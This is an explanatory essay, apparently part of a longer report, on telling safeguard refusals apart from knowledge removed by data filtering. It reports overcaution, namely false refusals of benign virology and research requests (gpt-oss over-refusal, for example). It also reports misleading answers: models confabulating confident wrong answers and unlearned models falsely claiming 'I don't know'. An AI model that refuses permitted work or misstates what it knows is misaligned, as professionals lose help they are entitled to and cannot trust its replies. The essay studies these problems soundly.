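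Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets more people run the test, because it adjusts the safeguards on models such as Opus 5.5 rather than providing a special version of them. The lowest tier covers malware analysis, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications for it within two days. An analyst whose request is blocked could therefore, if approved, try the same file on the same model later that week.

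If a verified user still gets no answer, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet refusals and classifier blocks on work that the programme allows. The task may also fall outside the user's tier. For example, the lowest tier doesn't cover exploit development.

OpenAI's verified access programme, Daybreak, shows how misleading a failed test can be about what a model knows. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models when OpenAI expanded the programme in August. Its Blue tier removes the system-level guardrails around GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's main general-purpose model. OpenAI's developer page, *Daybreak Blue*, lists the ordinary version of Sol behind this tier, so verified and unverified users get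 the same model.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models would respond to advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. One model, Sol, completed 1.5% of these requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. From those two figures alone, a reader might conclude that Sol lacked the knowledge to do the work.

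Other results make that very unlikely. In the example OpenAI published from this comparison, Sol explicitly declined the request both with and without the outer guardrails. On ExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can develop a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, Sol with Blue access beat OpenAI's specialist security model in the standard setting. Since Sol can write difficult exploits in a test environment, its refusal training, which Blue access left in place, probably explains most of its refusals.

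### When verified users get a different model

The test is much less informative when verification also changes the model. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists a separate model for Daybreak's more permissive tier, Red. This model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0% of the advanced requests. OpenAI built it on Sol, then trained it further to refuse less and to get better at specialised work such as finding unknown flaws. If Sol refuses a request and GPT-5.6-Cyber answers it, a researcher can't tell which of these changes made the difference.

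The completion rate can't settle this either, because it counts any response to a request, even a wrong one. In other tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but worse at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. These mixed differences in ability can hardly explain a jump from 2.0% to 95.0%. The extra training seems to have worked mainly by reducing refusals.

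Individual testimony mixes the effects of refusals with those of missing knowledge. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. He praised it for reasoning more accurately about what an exploit can do and for not refusing authorised researchers unnecessarily. His firm's work went faster, but we can't tell from his account how much of the gain came from each.

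Refusals were easier to tell from missing knowledge with the previous specialist model. In May, OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as "primarily trained to be more permissive" and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. If it answered where GPT-5.5 had refused, the simplest explanation was that GPT-5.5 had known the answer. Security researchers still complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, and it completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's August comparison. These researchers had passed the checks and received the specialist model, so they were complaining about refusals that remained in its training.

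By November the comparison had become harder again. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, calls the newest specialist model an Astra model, the same family as OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a major advance in security research and "more capable at finding and fixing vulnerabilities," so a good answer from GPT-6 Cyber is poor evidence that GPT-6 Astra had the knowledge to answer when it refused.

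### When missing knowledge causes refusals

Missing knowledge can also lead to refusals, although the discussion so far has treated a refusal as evidence of a safeguard and a wrong answer as evidence of a gap. To refuse only dangerous questions, a model has to distinguish them from harmless ones. A model with refusal training but little knowledge of virology may not distinguish a question about how a virus evades immunity from one about how a vaccine restores it, and may decline both.

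Lee and colleagues tested this idea in July 2026 while developing a method they call token inoculation. They took Qwen2.5-14B, a finished open-weight model, and continued its training on biology documents, inserting a special marker before each sentence that scored as hazardous, which was about 40% of them. They then trained the model on 2,000 questions about hazardous biology, with the marker before each answer. For 500 of those questions, they also included a version with a refusal in place of the marker and answer. The model therefore learned both the answers and that it should normally withhold them.

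The provider leaves the marker out in ordinary service. Without the marker, the model refused 86.3% of the hazardous questions in a multiple-choice test. When the provider supplied it, the model refused none and got 80.4% right, about the same as the original model's 79.2%. This works much like verified access, since the provider can release the knowledge without changing the model.

Token inoculation also led to fewer false refusals. The inoculated model refused 33 of 166 benign virology questions, while a copy with ordinary refusal training refused 97. Many virology questions produced internal activity, just before the model answered, that resembled the activity for hazardous ones. Among these overlapping questions, the copy refused benign and hazardous ones at the same rate. The inoculated model refused up to 100% of the hazardous ones but only about a third of the benign ones.

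The two copies had different training, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that knowledge made the difference. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a randomised experiment. They set the share of correct answers among the 2,000 marked answers at five levels, from 30% to 100%, and kept the refusals and other training data the same. They trained five copies at each level and excluded one whose refusal rates fell outside their limits, which left 24. Copies that had seen more correct answers retained more hazardous knowledge.

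The outcome they measured was refusal selectivity:

selectivity = 1 − (share of benign questions refused ÷ share of hazardous questions refused)

A model scores 0 if it refuses both kinds of question equally often and 1 if it refuses only the hazardous ones. In a separate test with written answers, the inoculated model refused 30.1% of the virology questions and 87.9% of the hazardous ones, which works out to a score of about 0.66. The score for ordinary refusal training works out to about 0.49.

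Across the 24 copies, selectivity rose with retained knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.54 (p < 0.01), where 0 means no tendency and 1 means the copies rank in the same order on both measures. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 15 copies and answers several sentences long, the correlation was 0.68 (p = 0.006).

These correlations use the knowledge each copy ended up with, which the researchers influenced but couldn't assign at random. They assigned the share of correct answers instead. The correlation with that share in the long-answer version is lower, at 0.52 (p = 0.045). The direction is the same, but the evidence for a causal effect is weaker than the higher correlations suggest.

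The experiment also differs from knowledge removal because every copy came from a model that had already learned biology in pretraining, and the less knowledgeable copies had been trained on false answers. Filtering leaves gaps, and a model may handle a gap differently from a false belief. Knowledge is also not enough by itself to make refusals precise. The copy with ordinary refusal training had no knowledge removed, yet it declined more than half of the benign virology questions. The model apparently had to learn the answers and the refusals together for its knowledge to help.

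Missing knowledge leads to refusals only if the model has also been trained to refuse. The researchers had not trained the unlearned copies to refuse, and those copies gave wrong answers instead. But commercial developers routinely train their models to refuse, so a company that removed dual-use knowledge would probably do both. Its users might then get more false refusals than before and complain about them in the same terms people use now.

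Verified access would be little help to those users. Loosening a classifier would leave the trained refusals in place, and a more permissive version of the model would still lack the knowledge. A better clue would be how well the model answered related questions that it didn't refuse. If those answers were often wrong, a virologist would have reason to suspect that the refusals also came from missing knowledge.

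## What a model says when the knowledge was never there

A model that doesn't know an answer usually gives one anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

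All three replies have the right format, and none is hedged. A model that was never trained on the relevant documents could give a virologist or security engineer equally confident answers about a virus or a software flaw.

### Why a model answers anyway

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text that resembles what people have written. The training text contains "she was born on" followed by a date so often that the model learns the pattern almost perfectly. A particular person's birthday may appear there only once or never, and the model can't work it out from any rule. When somebody asks for it, the model still gives a date, because a date normally comes next.

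Kalai and colleagues show that such errors would arise even if every training document were accurate. Their proof compares generating an answer with the easier task of judging one. Take a pile of statements, half of them from the training text and half of them random errors of the same kind. Then use the model's own probabilities to sort the pile, counting a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a set threshold. The model's error rate when it generates answers has a lower bound:

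error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know," and 364 wrong ones, so the second term is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the statistics of its training text at that threshold, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it misclassifies half of them, and the bound comes close to 100%. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but its output would no longer resemble the training text, so δ would be large.

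The result also suggests that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because many documents repeat it.

A pretraining filter makes more facts rare. A pathogen fact that was in hundreds of papers might remain in a single news report, or nowhere. The theorem doesn't apply exactly, because it assumes that users' questions cover the same subjects as the training text, in the same proportions, and users of a filtered model may ask about subjects the text hardly mentions. But Kalai and colleagues list this kind of mismatch as a further source of error, so it is unlikely to make the model more accurate.

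Declining is a separate behaviour that a model has to learn. People who don't know a fact seldom write a document saying so, which leaves the model few examples to imitate. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that a small, unaltered chat model declined or expressed uncertainty on fewer than 2% of questions from WMDP-Bio, an expert-written test that uses relatively harmless biology questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B also guessed rather than declined before any unlearning. When it had to write out its answers to hazardous questions, it got 56.7% wrong and declined 0.5%.

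Later training could correct this, but developers also want their models to do well on public tests, and most of those reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit. On a test that awards one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by declining.

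They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. The same guess would then earn 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 9 = −7 points on average, so the model would do better to decline. Under this rule, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than t.

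### What the filtering experiments measured

For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to train several models from scratch. The models differed only in their data and any safeguards added afterward. Filtering the data took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The stricter filter used only the list of terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that concentrated on instructive and specialist text. In the final phase, the milder filter also used a classifier trained on about 198,000 documents, which cut removals to about 5%. The filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one, so any difference between them should come from the content of that text.

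The team then tested the models on WMDP-Bio. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team kept only 868 questions whose answers three other models couldn't guess from the options alone. It also drew an overlapping set of 1,076 questions from the same test for a harder format, in which the options never appear together and the evaluators calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

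In the harder format, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models that had undergone circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. The team saw no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. The filtered models also relearned the subject more slowly than the alternatives did during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, which suggests that the knowledge was largely absent and not just suppressed.

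The filtered models could still use knowledge that somebody gave them, as their results with paper abstracts showed. EleutherAI suggests that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge that only trusted users could open. This would work like verified access, except that the safeguard would restrict the documents rather than the model. Without such a database, a virologist would have to know which paper to upload, and that may be what the virologist wanted to ask.

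None of this shows how the filtered models would reply to a user. The team skipped the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot because the tests didn't require it. In both formats, the evaluators record the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model can't decline, and a guess counts the same as a learned answer.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used similar tests. They trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, one with the hazardous material and one without. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only accuracy above the 25% that random guessing would achieve:

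(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept 67% of the advantage over chance and lost 33%. In absolute terms, it lost 2.9 percentage points.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the models were guessing. Suppose a model has learned the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, which makes k about 12% for the unfiltered model and 8% for the filtered one. By this estimate, both models were guessing on roughly nine questions in ten, and the filter added only about four more guesses per hundred questions. The estimate is rough because real models can rule out some options without having learned the answer. About a quarter of those guesses would be right on a multiple-choice test, but far fewer would be right if the model had to write the answer itself.

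Anthropic tested the models' harmless abilities with multiple-choice questions and by measuring how well they predicted ordinary prose and computer code. These tests can detect a general decline, but they can't show whether a chemist who asked the filtered model an open-ended question would get a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance.

### What filtered models wrote about botulism

Rathi and Radford let their filtered models write answers. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and tried to keep them from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of biology. One method, masking, kept medical words in the text but did not train the models to predict them. Another, removal, replaced those words with a placeholder. For comparison, they trained other models on data with whole documents removed.

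Removing individual words had a much larger effect than filtering out whole documents. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to match the largest word-removal model at predicting medical text, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

The researchers then trained the largest models to chat and asked them health questions that people often type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response was relevant, fluent and factually correct. Filtering individual words made correct responses 10 to 20 times rarer, a larger drop than filtering whole documents caused.

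The published sample covers five randomly chosen questions. One was how adults usually get botulism, and the masking model's answer was "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media can all contribute." Another was how to tell a cold from Covid, and all three filtered models gave answers that treated "cold" as low temperature. The document-filtered model's answer was that below 40°F it was likely a cold, and below 70°F it was likely Covid.

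Some of the document-filtered model's other errors were harder to spot. It attributed botulism to *Salmonella*, *E. coli* and other causes of food poisoning, and advised readers to avoid undercooked meat. Botulism is caused by a toxin from a different bacterium, *Clostridium botulinum*. The model also described diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as a rare condition in which the pancreas makes too little insulin. A reader with no medical training might believe either answer, because both use terms from roughly the right subject.

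None of the 15 answers from filtered models includes an admission that the model lacked the information. This suggests a pattern, but 15 answers to five questions can't establish a rate, and the models were very small by current standards. A larger filtered model would write better and have learned more about related subjects, so its mistakes might resemble the one about Salmonella more than the one about bullying.

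### The count nobody has published

No published study appears to have counted how often a filtered model makes up an answer, says it doesn't know or refuses when asked open-ended questions. EleutherAI and Anthropic used formats that couldn't record a model saying it didn't know. Rathi and Radford could have recorded this, but their judge gave only yes-or-no grades for relevance, fluency and correctness. They already had the models and the questions, so one more instruction to the judge would have produced the counts.

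A full experiment would give a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one the same chat training, ask both about the removed subject and related subjects, and classify each reply as correct, wrong, unsure or a refusal. The unfiltered model is essential because, as Qwen's results show, ordinary models also get many of these questions wrong without expressing doubt. Outsiders can't run this comparison on a released model trained on filtered data, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, without an unfiltered version.

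Unlearned models are the nearest substitute for models that never had the knowledge. The copy that Lee and colleagues treated with RMU almost never declined a hazardous question and got most of them wrong. They treated another copy with NPO, which trains a model away from the unwanted text. It declined none of the hazardous questions and got 97.5% of them wrong. It also never declined a benign virology question, but it answered only 5.4% correctly, compared with 34.3% for the original model.

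NPO is a crude method, and a filter that preserved ordinary biology would probably do much better on the benign questions. The errors may also look different, because unlearning damages knowledge a model already has, while filtering prevents that knowledge from forming. Gu and colleagues found that, when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, a model unlearned with RMU produced an invented description and one unlearned with NPO produced repeated symbols. There is no particular reason to expect strings of symbols from a filtered model, so a fluent invention seems more likely.

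A wrong answer can also be unsafe. Lee and colleagues had three language models check the replies to hazardous questions for usable details such as procedures and quantities. At least one of the three found such details in 13.8% of the RMU copy's replies, compared with 45.0% of the original model's. The user could therefore lose the correct answer while some of the danger remains.

### How often current models guess

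Commercial models vary greatly in their tendency to guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests them on 6,000 factual questions from six fields and penalises wrong answers but not refusals to answer. When the firm launched the test in November 2025, it found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question.

The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 15, its rate is 50%.

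In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. In late October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting can matter too, since Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 4% on medium effort.

Small models show that a lack of knowledge doesn't force a model to guess. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters and so can't store much knowledge. It may have reached that rate by declining almost every question, though, which takes no skill at telling what it knows from what it doesn't. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score that rewards correct answers and subtracts points for wrong ones.

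These rates don't measure the effect of filtering, because the companies disclose little about what they remove and the test doesn't focus on hazardous subjects. But if the same documents were missing from two models' training data, one like Argon would usually admit the gap, which a professional could notice and complain about, while one like Astra would more often give a false answer. Filtering alone wouldn't correct this tendency, because it removes facts without teaching the model to decline.

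### Teaching a model to admit the gap

A developer could filter the data and then train the model to say that it doesn't know. This is a serious reply to the worry about silent errors. The developer has the removed documents and can write practice questions from them, whereas nobody has a list of a model's ordinary gaps.

Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with medical words removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse notably more ordinary requests. The masking model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

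Their explanation is that the word-removal model only has to separate words it has practised from words it hasn't. This need not conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding, from the experiments on token inoculation, that refusals become more precise when a model knows more about the hazardous subject, because the two tasks differ. Rathi and Radford asked for a refusal on anything medical. Their small models with filtered words did substantially worse than the unfiltered one when they had to tell text on neurology from text on infectious disease.

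A developer could therefore probably teach a filtered model to decline all questions about a field. Teaching it to decline only the dangerous ones would be harder, and professionals need answers to the rest. If the model declined them all, it would say "I don't know" to a virologist's harmless questions that it could have answered.

Gu and colleagues tested more directly whether models that had unlearned hazardous biology would admit ignorance. When a model declined a question or expressed uncertainty, they followed up to see whether it would stick to that response. They gave some models ordinary training to say "I don't know" and trained others with ReVa, a method they developed. ReVa uses 20 prompts that an unlearned model declined to find the internal activity that accompanies declining, then trains the model to reproduce that activity on the forgotten subject.

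| Model | Declined or unsure at first | Still declined after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

The large rise from 1.4% shows that later training can change this behaviour, and ReVa took only about six minutes on two graphics processors. But after ordinary training, more than half of the admissions disappeared when someone asked again, as a professional who doubts an answer is quite likely to do. Even the best combination failed to give a lasting admission on more than a third of the questions. These were small models, and nobody has run the same test on filtered ones.

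A model's admission of ignorance can also be false. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option on a multiple-choice test, models trained with NPO and similar unlearning methods chose it very often. They chose it about as often when the team replaced the text with "I like the weather in California." Once the team shuffled the options, an NPO model picked "I don't know" 19% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. Another method taught a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it could still answer in multiple-choice form, so a user who gets that reply can't be sure the knowledge is missing.

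*BLADE* (2026) presents an unlearning method that sometimes makes a model output meaningless symbols on the forgotten subject. The paper describes this as better than a plausible error because the user can see that something is missing. A developer could then convert the symbols into a standard "I don't know." That might work for unlearning, where the training itself produces the symbols, but software would have nothing so obvious to detect in a filtered model that writes fluently about bullying and botulism.

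The developer would also have to accept lower scores on the nine benchmarks that give no credit for declining. On those benchmarks, a model that declines when it lacks the knowledge can't outscore an otherwise identical model that guesses, and it scores lower whenever a guess is right.

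## Complaints about models whose training data was filtered

The filtered models in those experiments had few everyday users, if any. Public complaints about removed knowledge can come only from users of released models, and few developers say they removed hazardous material before training one. OpenAI has disclosed this for two releases, and the builders of two biological models have also disclosed it. The clearest case of complaints involves an older image generator whose makers filtered out sexual content.

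### What OpenAI disclosed

According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI trained GPT-4o on data up to October 2023 and used safety classifiers to filter out harmful material, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content. The company still did most of its effective safety work after pretraining, because filtering can't deal with harms that depend on context.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters on the training data, with particular attention to "hazardous biosecurity knowledge." *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, adds that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

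OpenAI didn't publish how much text the filters removed or which topics lost the most. Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, complained about this secrecy to Fortune, saying that companies hide pretraining details for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*).

A disclosed filter may also be unrelated to dual-use knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, with tailored detection of individual harms left for later. A biologist who found that Beam lacked knowledge about viruses would have little reason to blame those filters.

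### What gpt-oss users complained about

Many users complained that gpt-oss refused too much. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, collects reactions from the first days. One user typed lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" and couldn't get the model to name the song, although it sometimes completed a lyric when it hadn't first avoided the subject. VentureBeat's *The initial reactions to OpenAI's landmark open source gpt-oss models* reports that the larger model complied with under 40% of requests on SpeechMap, a test that includes politically sensitive prompts. This put it near the bottom of comparable open models.

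One user complained on behalf of scientists in a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Gpt5 20b oss censorship and limits*. The user had asked the smaller model for a short summary of a research paper, but it cited copyright policy and produced disconnected snippets. The user objected that researchers would have to redo the work themselves, and that this was hardest on those without subscriptions or commercial summarising tools.

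Both failures look like the result of refusal training about copyright rather than a filter for weapons material. The model had evidently learned some of the lyrics, and it cited a policy when it declined to summarise the paper.

Other users complained that gpt-oss knew very little. *This model is unbelievably ignorant*, a Hugging Face post by phil111, describes asking it for the six main characters of the sitcom *Two and a Half Men* and the actors who played them. The model got two right, gave a third character the wrong actor, and invented three women who weren't in the show, though it correctly dated the first episode to 2003. The same user found that Gemma 3 and Mistral Small, open-weight models of similar size, knew far more about popular culture.

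But phil111 also reported that gpt-oss answered all of their science and mathematics questions correctly, "including very hard ones." The gaps they found were in its knowledge of television, films, games and music. If a biosecurity filter had caused those gaps, one would expect them to be largest in biology and smaller in less related subjects.

OpenAI itself had reported poor results for gpt-oss in the model card, on two tests of factual recall run without web access. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions, and PersonQA has questions about people. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, one of its closed models. The last column below shows what remains after subtracting the right and wrong answers.

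| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% |
| PersonQA, gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |
| PersonQA, gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% |

OpenAI calls the share of wrong answers the hallucination rate, while Artificial Analysis defines it as how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer. By the second definition, the larger gpt-oss model's rate on SimpleQA was 94% and o4-mini's was 98%. On PersonQA, gpt-oss's rate was 70% and o4-mini's was 56%. The gpt-oss model clearly answered fewer questions correctly than o4-mini, but it didn't consistently guess more often on the ones it couldn't answer.

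### Whether the filter was to blame

OpenAI attributes these results to size, since smaller models store less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. The table offers some support for this. The two gpt-oss models went through the same CBRN filters, yet the larger one got two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions right.

Size can't explain everything, because phil111's comparison models were about as small. Many users suspected synthetic data, meaning training text written by another language model. Goedecke, in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, compares gpt-oss to Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained on synthetic and curated text and did better on benchmarks than in practice. Goedecke guessed that OpenAI had used "a heavily filtered or synthetic dataset" because a model that has never seen unpleasant material is safer to release. Goedecke comes closest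 to blaming a safety filter, but was thinking mainly of erotic role-play and had no inside information.

Other users thought OpenAI had different motives, such as avoiding copyrighted text, and phil111 suspected the company of making its free models dull to protect ChatGPT. VentureBeat raises filtered training data as a possible reason the model seemed reluctant to criticise China and Russia, but that would be a political filter. Some of the bad results may not have come from the model itself. A tester quoted by thezvi scored the larger model at 35.5% through one route to outside hosting companies and 40.2% through another.

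The CBRN filters probably didn't cause gpt-oss's poor recall of a sitcom cast. GPT-4o's training data had gone through the same filters, and a commenter in the Hugging Face thread cited GPT-4o as a model full of popular knowledge. No user in these discussions traced a gap in biology knowledge to the filters either.

Filtering the training data of gpt-oss may have caused little loss for users to complain about. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which performs about as well on general benchmarks but didn't have the same cut in biology data. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't hide its knowledge, and expected it to do better than gpt-oss on biology, but it didn't. The biology scores of gpt-oss were in line with its general ability.

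The comparison is a better test of halving the biology datasets than of the CBRN filters, because the team doesn't specify whether o4-mini's data also went through those filters. Even so, it suggests that gpt-oss's users, such as virologists, may not have complained because the data cuts removed little that the model needed. If so, we can't infer from the lack of complaints what users would lose if the removal were more effective.

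### Models of DNA and proteins

Biological foundation models learn from sequences much as language models learn from text. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of DNA from about 9 trillion letters. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, also excluded a large set of viral proteins.

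Removing data measurably affected these models. *The time window before biological AI spreads* says that leaving out these viruses weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that the model produced only random DNA when researchers asked it to write sequences for the excluded viruses. ESM3-open became substantially worse at predicting what mutations do to viral proteins, but little worse on other proteins.

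Virologists' published reactions to the filtering of training data are mild. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* presents LucaVirus, a model built specifically for viruses. Its introduction mentions that "technical and biosafety challenges" had limited the use of the ESM and Evo models in virology, and then moves on to the new model. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on classifying viruses and identifying their hosts, sorts DNA models by whether they were trained on diverse viruses, only on viruses that infect bacteria, or on none. It treats the missing data as a known property of a model and measures it.

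Some researchers approved of the filtering. Brian Hie, one of Evo's developers, told The New York Times (2026), "We just wanted to be extra careful." Moritz Hanke, who studies biosecurity, called the precaution commendable, particularly because nobody gives developers guidance on what to do. Neither was a virologist trying to use Evo on a human virus, so their approval is weak evidence of how much the filtering hindered virologists who were.

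### How much a protein model loses

Evo 2 and ESM3-open are limited as evidence because a filtered model alone does not directly show what the same model would have done with the missing data. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained both filtered and unfiltered versions. They used the design of ESM-2, an earlier protein model that learns by filling in hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Their models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and all trained for the same number of steps.

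The team tried several filters. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the entries. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, or 4.8%. Performance on non-viral proteins stayed almost the same.

In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and each ranking's score was its rank correlation with laboratory measurements. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements. The loss wasn't statistically significant for models with fewer than 650 million parameters.

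Filtering hurt larger models more because they would have gained more from the removed data. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score on viral proteins improved by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical text suggest that the same holds for text models. If so, users who don't mind a filter on a small model might still object to it on a large one.

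The average also hides large differences between viruses:

| Virus family | Sets of measurements | Change in score at 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae, which includes HIV | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae, which includes dengue | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae, which includes influenza | 9 | −0.018 |

The estimated loss for the dengue family is based on only three sets, and its margin of error includes zero. The evidence for a difference between HIV and influenza is much stronger. An influenza researcher could use the filtered model for months, find nothing wrong and truthfully tell colleagues that the filter was harmless, while an HIV researcher would lose a great deal.

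Even the HIV researcher might not notice the filter's effect. The model still ranks every mutation it receives, and a bad ranking, like a language model's confabulated answer, looks like a good one until somebody checks it, in this case against laboratory data. ESM-2 models are relatively weak on viral proteins even without a filter, so the researcher might blame a failed prediction on the model's ordinary limits.

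A researcher who did notice the lost performance could train the model further instead of complaining. Maiwald and colleagues restored the performance of the filtered models by training them on the missing proteins. For the largest model, this took at most $79 of computing time and slightly reduced its performance on non-viral proteins. The sequences are mostly public and the developers of such models typically release the weights, so a laboratory with the necessary skills can repair the gap itself, which customers of a closed commercial model can't do.

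These numbers should be read with some caution because the team trained only one copy of each model, and a correlation with laboratory measurements doesn't show how much time or how many discoveries were lost. But they directly measure the effect of removing the data, and no complaint about Evo 2 or ESM3-open provides evidence nearly as direct.

### When the complaints were right

In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of links to captioned pictures. A classifier had scored each picture for how likely it was to be sexually explicit. Stability AI kept only pictures with a score below 0.1, so it threw out even a picture rated 85% likely to be harmless.

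Users soon complained that the new version was worse at drawing people. About two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1 and confirmed in its release notes that the filter was the cause. The filter had drastically reduced the number of people in the training data, so users had to work harder to get good human figures. The company loosened the filter to reduce false positives, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 for the last part of the additional training.

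This worked because anybody can see when an arm bends the wrong way. Earlier versions also drew many bad arms, so a bad arm alone wouldn't have proved much, but users could run the same prompt through version 1.5 and compare the two pictures. They also knew about the filter because Stability AI had announced it.

The same users also complained that adding an artist's name to a prompt no longer reproduced that artist's style very well. Many concluded that Stability AI had deleted the artists' work, which was mostly wrong. Emad Mostaque, who ran the company, said it hadn't filtered out artists. Version 2.0 used a different text encoder, the component that converts a prompt into numbers for the image generator, and the old encoder had apparently recognized more artists' names. Users could see the change by comparing the two versions, but the versions differed in more than their training data.

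### Three conditions for detecting removal

A complaint can be evidence that filtering removed knowledge if three conditions hold. The user must be able to see the error, or there will be no complaint. The user must also be able to compare the model with a similar one that kept the data, or they can't tell whether the filter caused the gap or all such models have it. And the developer must have disclosed what it removed, or the user has to guess at the cause, as phil111 did.

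| Model | Visible error | Comparison model | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Yes | Version 1.5, although its text encoder also differed | Yes |
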